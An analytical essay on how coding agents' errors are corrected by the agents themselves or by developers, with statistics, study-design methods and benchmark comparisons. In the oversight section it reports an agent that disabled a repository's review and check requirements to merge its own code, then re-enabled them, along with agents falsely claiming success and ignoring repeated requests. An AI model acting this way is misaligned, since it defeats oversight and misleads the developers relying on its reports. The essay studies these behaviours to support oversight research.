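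The agent's ability to correct itself is especially hard to see because of the order of a conversation. After replying, the agent normally waits for the developer's next message. If that message is the objection, the agent has had no later turn in which to correct itself. In six of the seven example episodes that Tang and colleagues reproduce, the objection is the next message after the agent's mistake. The quotations for the other episode, about the cloud configuration, begin with the developer's complaint, so they don't show how long the mistake had stood.

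The self-correction rate is therefore low partly because developers complain promptly. An agent gets a chance to correct itself on a later turn only if the developer first writes about something else, because they either missed the error or didn't mind it. The dataset mostly leaves out these cases.

The evidence that developers stop damage from spreading has a similar gap. If they do, errors they caught late should have done more damage than similar errors they caught at once. Tang and colleagues don't report how severity varied with the time developers took to object, so the low level of damage could equally come from the kind of work involved. A wrong colour on a personal website, for example, does little harm however long it stays there.

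### What developers contribute when they object

Only some of the developers' objections require a person's judgement. In four of the seven example episodes, the objection is error output from a program. One agent blamed a failed build on old files that it claimed were no longer in the project. The developer reran the build and pasted in the same errors, which named those files. Another developer pasted in a failing test that the agent had written. A third passed on the PowerShell error, and a fourth reported a missing database column.

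An agent with permission to run the build or the tests could have seen some of these errors without the developer's help. This kind of pushback is evidence that agents need feedback, which doesn't have to come from a person. The missing database column was harder to catch because someone had to think of trying the feature. The agent had just declared all ten parts of the task complete, and the database reported the error only when the developer tried to add an extra IP address.

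Other objections include something the developer hadn't said before. When the developer with the landscape slide replied that the whole presentation should be 16:9 landscape, they corrected an edit they hadn't asked for, but they also stated a preference that doesn't appear in the earlier quotations. Baumann and colleagues also count simple changes of mind as pushback. Even a perfect agent would receive messages like these, because it can't follow a wish the developer hasn't yet expressed.

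The best evidence that human oversight is still needed comes from objections that depend on the developer's own judgement. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column hold empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration procedure. Both versions might run without an error, so the objection has to come from someone who knows why the change should stay small. Even in such cases, an automatic check could enforce some written constraints, such as a list of files the agent may edit.

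Tang and colleagues don't report how many objections fall into each of these groups. Their seven examples can't be used to estimate the numbers, because the paper gives one for each type of failure, however common the type is. Violated constraints and misread requests are the largest categories, which suggests that many objections depended on knowing what the developer wanted. Yet in *Programming by Chat*, failure reports outnumbered redirections of working code by more than three to one. A failure report can be a pasted error or the result of careful testing, so the ratio doesn't measure how much judgement developers supplied.

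### Better evidence for oversight

Wang and colleagues' *FeatureArc* benchmark is the closest available substitute for the missing comparison, though it used set tasks instead of real sessions. In those tasks, an error that survived the first reply usually stayed if nobody mentioned it.

Developers also can't always rely on an agent's account of its own work, since Transluce found that agents sometimes falsely claimed success. Agents sometimes remove checks that others have set up, too. In one session Transluce describes, a repository's rules required an approving review and a passing automatic check before anyone could merge code into the main branch. The agent told the user that it was merging, switched off both requirements, merged its own work and switched them back on. The merge triggered an automatic deployment. Transluce found that agents in the severe cases often justified skipping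 a check as pragmatic, especially when they considered the change minor. An agent's opinion of whether its work needs review is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to review it.

In Tang and colleagues' data, some agents kept ignoring plain requests even after repeated pushback from developers, such as requests to reuse an existing to-do list or to stop asking for confirmation. These cases support the need for oversight, but they also show that telling an agent about a problem doesn't always solve it.

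Because Claude Code asks for clarification far less often than developers push back or interrupt, Baumann and colleagues suggest that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to ask for guidance. The gap between the two rates offers some support for this, but like the resolution figures, it doesn't show which objections a question would have prevented or which errors the agent would have found later.

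The evidence supports checking finished work by some means the agent doesn't control, and firmly limiting actions that are hard to undo. It gives much weaker support for having a person follow every turn. Tests, access restrictions and review before merging could provide part of this oversight, but someone still has to decide what the tests should check and which actions to restrict.

### Whether agents need less correction than before

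Tang and colleagues found that the number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their fitted line has a slope of −0.000264 per day, or about 12 fewer episodes per 100 messages over the whole period. That fall is very large compared with the average rates of 13.2 in IDE sessions and 5.1 in CLI sessions.

The changing mix of sessions probably explains only part of the fall. CLI sessions have the lower rate and became a larger part of the data in later months, so the overall rate would have fallen even if the rate in each setting had stayed the same. At the average rates, a complete switch from IDE to CLI sessions would lower the overall rate by about 8 episodes per 100 messages. The fitted line falls by 12, even though the switch was only partial. This comparison is rough because a straight line can exaggerate a sudden change.

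Checking this would require estimating the overall rate separately for IDE and CLI sessions. Tang and colleagues don't report those estimates, although they did break down the share of each type of failure by setting. Their replication package contains data on every session, so someone else could calculate them. Even if the rate fell in both settings, the cause could be something other than better agents, such as developers checking less carefully or different people starting to publish their logs.

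Two types of failure, violated constraints and inaccurate self-reporting, grew as a share of episodes. The increase in violated constraints was statistically significant in IDE and CLI sessions separately, so the changing mix of sessions doesn't fully explain it. The increase in inaccurate self-reporting was significant only when the two settings were combined. Inaccurate self-reporting makes up 26.66% of CLI episodes and 20.36% of IDE episodes, so adding more CLI sessions would raise its overall share even if agents reported their work as accurately as before. The paper's abstract presents both increases without this distinction.

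Violated constraints can make up a growing share of episodes while becoming less frequent. If the overall rate halved while violated constraints rose from 35% to 45% of episodes, developers would meet over a third fewer violations per message. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and apparent completion more than obedience to a developer's particular rules, which are harder to measure. That is plausible, but developers may also have started giving agents more rules, and so more chances to break one. The paper doesn't measure how many rules developers set.

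SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues, covers a later period and shows no obvious improvement. It reports that rates of pushback, interruption and questions from the agent stayed relatively stable from January to September 2026. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier fall, since the two periods overlap by only four months and pushback is a much broader measure than an episode.

The rates may have stayed stable because agents got no better at doing what developers wanted, or because developers gave better agents harder work. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. If developers hand over more of the work and still push back just as often, agents may be getting more done for each correction. But the median length of an agent's turn hardly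 changed, which suggests that typical requests did not become much larger, although faster models could hide such a change. The set of repositories also more than tripled between releases, so the trend partly compares different developers.

Errors in the pushback labels could also hide a real improvement. If the model that assigned them was about 79% accurate on messages both with and without pushback, a true fall from 50% to 40% would appear as a fall to about 44%. Developers' changes of mind further obscure the trend. The stable rates are decent evidence that developers spent a similar proportion of their messages steering the agent in September as in January, but poor evidence that the agents hadn't improved.

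### Misalignment in consecutive sessions

If a session contained misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 51.9% chance of containing some too, compared with 33.6% after a session without misalignment. When both sessions contained misalignment, an operational error, such as a malformed command, was about four times as likely as usual in the second session if there had been one in the first. Faulty code was 1.6 times as likely as usual if the first session had also contained it. Tang and colleagues conclude that such problems tend to recur until someone deals with the source.

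If a developer corrects a wrong path or an unsuitable command in the chat but leaves the project's setup and written instructions as they were, a new session may well begin with the same problem. To avoid repeating the correction, the developer would need to make a lasting change to the project.

However, the overall pattern could arise even if no problems carried over between sessions. Suppose half of all sessions come from difficult projects, where 62% of sessions contain misalignment, and half from easy ones, where 20% do. Suppose also that within each project, one session has no effect on the next. A session with misalignment is then more likely to come from a difficult project, and so is the session after it. The chance of misalignment would be 51.8% after a session with misalignment and 33.5% after one without, almost exactly the published figures.

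Real projects vary in difficulty, and some developers complain more readily than others. The persistence figures therefore don't show whether agents benefit from correction, or whether an objection in one session helps prevent an error in the next. Comparing sessions before and after a developer changed the project's instructions would be more informative.

### How far the results apply to other developers

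Tang and colleagues note that public, opt-in logs favour early adopters and leave out most private projects and company work. Company code could need more oversight, since an agent may struggle with an old, undocumented system and a mistake may affect paying customers. But companies also often require reviews and restrict access, so a developer's objection in the chat may be only one of several safeguards.

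Developers who install Entire may also be unusually attentive, because the tool helps people track what agents did to their code. That would make pushback more common in SWE-chat than elsewhere, especially since about 16% of its sessions come from Entire's own repository.

Tang and colleagues' sessions end in April 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so their rates may not describe current agents. *FeatureArc* included both models, but it used set tasks, so it doesn't show how often they make errors in real sessions or how much damage those errors cause.

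The IDE sessions in the public logs are typical at least in length. Their median of three user messages matches the median in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, in which Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions by 3.2 million people in the United States during the first week of June 2026. Tang and colleagues' data include only 366 sessions identified as Copilot.

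Copilot users and their work may still differ from those in the public IDE logs. Copilot activity fell at weekends, which suggests many people used it at work, whereas most of the public IDE logs came from small personal projects. The largest group of Copilot users, 41.7%, mostly had the agent read and search code, and only 30.4% had it do a balanced mix of reading, editing and running code. An agent that only reads code can mislead a developer but has little opportunity to damage anything, so a severity rate from sessions full of edits wouldn't apply to all users of coding agents.

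Liu and colleagues also give evidence that agents deal with failures before they reply. In 9.1% of turns, tools failed repeatedly and the agent kept retrying without the user, typically calling the language model 36 times per turn. That share implies more than 8 million such turns in the week's sample. In one, a command failed, and the agent checked the errors, edited a file and rebuilt the project. Developers' objections can't reveal this kind of work, and it weakens any claim that agents generally need a person to tell them when something has gone wrong.

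The Copilot data can't show how often the retries succeeded or whether the finished work was what the user wanted. To protect privacy, Liu and colleagues collected no prompts, replies or code, so they couldn't measure pushback or correction either. They did record when a user cancelled a turn, and used this to help predict how long a session would stay idle. These records could provide an interruption rate for ordinary Copilot users, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

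## Designing a study that can compare self-correction with human correction

A study that compares self-correction with human correction has to start from the agents' errors instead of the developers' complaints. It must then establish who fixed each error first, account for sessions that end before anyone fixes the error, and test what happens if the developer says nothing. None of the session studies described so far does all of this, though researchers have tried most of the steps separately.

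### Finding the errors

The study should sample agent turns at random, whether or not the developer objected to them, because starting from objections would leave out the errors that agents fixed early. The log also has to keep sessions that never led to a commit, and the study should limit how many turns come from any one repository.

Many turns will contain no departure, so reviewers can save work by checking a larger share of the turns that drew an objection and weighting the results afterwards. Suppose developers objected after 4,500 of 10,000 turns. Reviewers check 500 turns with an objection and find 300 departures, then check 500 without one and find 50. Each reviewed turn with an objection represents nine such turns, and each one without represents 11, so the estimate is 2,700 + 550 = 3,250 departures. If reviewers find almost nothing in the turns without an objection, they are probably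 still relying on complaints to find departures.

To avoid that, reviewers should first judge each turn using everything before the developer's next message, including the commands the agent ran and their output, but not the message itself. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that uses this kind of record to detect a coding agent's misbehaviour while the agent is still working. A second group of reviewers can then judge the same turns with the next message visible. Some departures will appear only at this stage, because the developer hadn't yet said what they wanted. These need their own label, since the agent had little chance of noticing them alone.

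Tests can find errors that nobody mentioned, but a failed test isn't always the agent's fault. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) ran tests after every turn of simulated debugging sessions. One test looked for a battery-level function under the name used in the original fix. The agent had written a function with the same 22 voltage-to-percentage values under a different name, so the test failed on working code. The researchers' system allowed a rewritten test in such cases if it still failed on the code as it was before the agent's changes.

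It would also help to run the whole detection procedure on code that developers accepted. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with a benchmark built from recorded sessions, scoring the original sessions' code by the same rules as new agents' code. The original code passed on only 73 of 93 tasks (78%). About 35% of the unmet goals concerned the process, such as explaining a change to the user, which can't be judged from finished code. A detector that flagged a fifth of accepted work for reasons like these would badly inflate the number of departures.

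If a language model does the labelling, people need to check it on enough self-corrections, which are rare. If the model recognises about 90% of them, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 35 true self-corrections. A random validation sample would contain very few, so the researchers have to look for them deliberately. Review by a second model can't replace this human check. In UserSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 reviewed each other's verdicts, and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote 62.4% while Claude Opus 5 rewrote 25.4%. This could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol was stricter or that Claude Opus 5 wrote worse verdicts.

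### Recording who noticed and who fixed

For each departure, the record should show who noticed it first, who made the first complete fix, and when each happened. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) shows why noticing and fixing need separate entries. In three experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents, errors that the person caught in others' work made up 18%, 8% and 18% of all corrections. The person often caught problems that required scientific judgement but made only one fix, so a study that recorded only fixes would have put the human contribution near zero. Between 32% and 41% of the corrections needed only a clarification, so the record also needs a way to mark errors that required no repair.

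A study of coding agents should count fixes the agent made before replying as self-corrections. Error output pasted by the user should have its own label, because an automatic check could have supplied it. The labeling rules also have to cover partial repairs in advance. If two reviewers often disagree about who fixed an error, the rules are probably too vague for comparing small percentages.

### When the session ends first

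A departure that is still unfixed when the session ends has an unknown outcome, so it shouldn't count as a failure. But excluding such departures would bias the comparison in favour of whichever kind of fix tends to happen quickly.

Researchers should therefore follow the code after the session, through later commits, pull requests and further sessions. Thirty days is a reasonable period, and is the window Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used for merged agent code. With a fixed period, observation usually stops because the time is up, not because the developer was satisfied or gave up. Someone still has to check that a later edit repaired the particular departure. If many of the supposed fixes only touch the same file, this check may have failed.

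Self-correction, correction after pushback and developer takeover are *competing outcomes*, because once one of them has fixed the departure, the others can't. The *cumulative incidence* of an outcome is the estimated share of all departures that have ended that way by a given time. For outcome *k* up to step *t*, it is

*C*ₖ(*t*) = sum over steps *j* ≤ *t* of *S*(*j* − 1) × *d*ₖ(*j*) / *n*(*j*).

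Here *n*(*j*) is the number of departures still unfixed and under observation at the start of step *j*, and *d*ₖ(*j*) is the number fixed in way *k* at that step. *S*(*j* − 1) is the estimated share still unfixed after the previous step. *S* starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 1 − *d*(*j*)/*n*(*j*), where *d*(*j*) is the total number fixed at that step, in any way.

The table applies this to 100 invented departures, 30 of which drop out of observation unfixed.

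| Step | Unfixed and observed at start | Self-corrected | Corrected after pushback | Developer takeover | Observation ends | Estimated share still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 70% |
| Next turn | 60 | 3 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 35% |
| Turn after that | 20 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 10 | 17.5% |
| Total count | | 34 | 32 | 4 | 30 | |
| Cumulative incidence | | 35.25% | 42% | 5.25% | | 17.5% |

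In the second step, 24 of the 60 remaining departures (40%) are corrected after pushback. Since 70% of all departures are still unfixed, this adds 28 percentage points. The third step adds 40% of 35%, or 14 points, for a total of 42%.

Self-corrections slightly outnumber corrections after pushback in the raw counts, 34 to 32, but the cumulative incidence is higher for correction after pushback, at 42% compared with 35%. Most self-corrections happened before any session could end, while a correction after pushback needs the session to continue.

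A common mistake is to estimate each outcome separately, treating the other kinds of fix as if observation had stopped. With these numbers, that gives 37% for self-correction, 64% for correction after pushback and 10% for takeover, which add up to an impossible 111%.

The method assumes that the departures that dropped out would have ended like those still observed. This is doubtful if developers end sessions when they are pleased or fed up, so a study should also report the lowest and highest possible shares. Here, the self-corrected share could be from 34% to 64%, depending on how the 30 unknown cases ended. Following the code for longer narrows that range.

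### How many cases the comparison needs

Suppose that one agent self-corrects 3% of resolved cases and another 5%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power) and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists (the significance level). The number of resolved cases needed for each agent is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

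With rates of 0.03 and 0.05, this comes to about 1,500. The table's last column shows how many episodes that would take if only 9.33% had a visible resolution, the share Tang and colleagues found.

| Rates to tell apart | Resolved cases per agent | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 | 56,800 |
| 3% and 5% | 1,500 | 16,100 |
| 3% and 10% | 190 | 2,000 |

To distinguish a rate of 3% from one of 5%, a study would therefore need about as many episodes per agent as Tang and colleagues found in their whole dataset. If follow-up revealed the outcome in half of the cases, about 3,000 episodes per agent would be enough.

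These figures assume independent cases and perfect labels. If each repository supplied five cases and the correlation within repositories was 0.1, the sample would have to be 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as large, or about 2,100 resolved cases. Labelling errors can increase the required sample even more. If the judge missed a fifth of the self-corrections and wrongly counted 2% of the other fixes as self-corrections, rates of 3% and 5% would appear as 4.3% and 5.9%. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 3,100 resolved cases, even without clustering.

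### Replaying a session without the objection

Even a complete record can't show whether an agent would have fixed an error if the developer hadn't pointed it out first. Researchers can estimate this with an experiment. They restore the code and conversation to the point just after the agent replied without fixing the error, then send a neutral message such as "continue" in place of the developer's objection. Because the same agent may act differently on each run, they repeat this several times and compare the results with runs that received the original objection.

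Researchers can test other messages to learn what kind of feedback the agent needed. In a hypothetical result, agents fix 80% of the errors after the objection, 60% after seeing only the output of a failed test, and 15% after the neutral message. Compared with the neutral message, the objection raises the repair rate by 65 percentage points, but test output alone raises it by 45. In another set of runs, researchers could send the developer's next unrelated request, which is closer to what happens when somebody misses an error.

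Agents may take "Continue" as a hint that something is unfinished. Researchers can test this by sending it after turns with no known error. If agents often start changing correct code, the message isn't neutral. Researchers also have to check for new damage after every run. In *LongCLI-Bench* (2026), agents repeated command-line tasks with feedback from the previous round. Between the second and third rounds, the pass rate on tests of previously working behaviour rose from 95% to 100% for GPT-5.3-Codex but fell from 95% to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6.

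Only some sessions can be replayed. For SWE-Together, Wu and colleagues turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions (0.97%) into tasks, because they needed a recoverable version of the code and a result they could check locally. They also excluded sessions in which the human had written most of the final change, which removes many possible takeovers. Any estimate from replays applies only to the selected sessions, and to the model used in the replay if the original is no longer available.

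Researchers could avoid some of these problems by varying the feedback the agent receives in live sessions. They could randomly choose sessions in which the agent automatically receives test results before replying, then compare how often developers object in those sessions and in the others. Developers could still object to anything, including a dangerous command. Experiments that withhold an objection from the agent should run in an isolated copy of the project.

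### Benchmarks with simulated users

Three recent benchmarks, SWE-Together, UserSWE and *SWE-INTERACT*, come close to this design by using a language model as the developer. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) turns fully specified programming tasks into conversations.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Agents tested | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, *SWE-Together* | 109 from recorded sessions | 7 models | Sends feedback based on the original user's messages when the agent's work calls for it |
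| Raghavendra and colleagues, *SWE-INTERACT* | 75 from three existing benchmarks | 5 models | Starts with a vague request, inspects the code and reveals requirements gradually |
| Wu and colleagues, *UserSWE* | 72 bug-fixing tasks | 11 agents | Reports problems after each turn, sometimes vaguely or with a wrong idea of the cause |

In SWE-Together, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest success rate (63%) and the lowest correction score (1.38 per task), which counts each explicit correction as one and each softer nudge as 0.2. MiniMax-2.7 had the lowest success rate (40%) and the highest correction score (2.17). Across the seven models, success rate and correction score were strongly inversely correlated (−0.92). This fits the idea that better agents need less correction, but it doesn't show that they correct themselves more often, since they may just make fewer errors.

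The simulated user in SWE-Together stays silent by default, and the agent receives a neutral instruction to continue. Keeping the user silent for the whole task would nearly provide the missing comparison, but Wu and colleagues report no such run.

SWE-INTERACT compares each conversation with a run in which the agent received all the requirements at once. In conversation, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 48.0% to 24.7%. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the reasons for 287 failures. About a third of the labels were for forgotten requirements, which a reminder might have fixed. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, so the agent was not clearly to blame.

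UserSWE measures success after every turn, which gives something like a cumulative incidence curve. GPT-6 Astra had solved 12.5% of tasks after one turn and 81.9% after eight. Claude Fable 5.1 started higher, at 31.9%, but finished at 76.4%. The benchmark's design explains part of the rise, because 22 of the tasks have a second issue that comes up later. The simulated user also keeps providing information, so the later successes can't be counted as self-corrections.

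None of the three benchmarks can measure developer takeover, because the simulated users only send messages and never repair the code themselves.

### Whether simulated users behave like real ones

The best comparisons with people come from customer service. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, using the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators generally gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people than with real users, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions.

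*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the simulator moved an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A separate comparison with users in the United States found that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. Some of this pattern is expected, because the paper sorted tasks by their results in only five simulated runs. An agent may have failed all five runs of a task partly through bad luck.

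Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that customer-service results may not carry over to coding, but the coding benchmarks are also sensitive to which model simulates the user. In SWE-INTERACT, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. The difference is only six tasks out of 75, so chance could explain it. The number of user messages per task changed more clearly, from about seven to 12.

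In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) provide more direct evidence by comparing user simulators on 89 recorded coding sessions. They instructed one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to, and a second, "careful" agent to avoid them. The careful agent should score higher with a realistic simulator, because the score rewards finished work and penalises extra messages. With their own simulator, the careful agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest. With the simulators modelled on SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT, its win rates were 55.6% and 50.6%, neither distinguishable from chance.

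In 96.1% of replays, the SWE-Together simulator at least once let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in. The SWE-WhatIf simulator did so in 5.6%. An independent check would help, because a language model labelled these errors and Kim and colleagues were testing a rival to their own design. In Wu and colleagues' own test, four people compared real and simulated conversations and mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, which is close to guessing. Both results can be right, because a simulated message can sound human but come at the wrong time.

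A study of correction should therefore test *when* the simulated user objects. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulator's decisions with those of five researchers in 790 cases. The simulator objected in 95.3% of the cases where a correction was due, and 86.4% of its corrections were warranted. But its feedback identified the specific preference involved only 66.8% of the time. This is the right kind of test, though five people are too few to represent developers in general.

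Simulators built from recordings also treat errors the developer missed as acceptable. Kim and colleagues, for example, assume that the user accepted every result the developer didn't object to. Replaying the session with a fixed neutral message avoids much of this problem, because nobody has to guess what the developer would have said.

### Checklist for citing a correction rate

- Give the numerator and the denominator.
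- Give the share of cases with an unknown outcome alongside the rate.
- State whether the study could count errors that the agent fixed before replying.
- Write "after pushback" unless an experiment showed that the pushback was necessary.
- For a small percentage, include the number of cases and the accuracy of the labels for that class.
- Name the agents, the dates and the release of the dataset.
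- Say whether the users were real or simulated, and which model played them.
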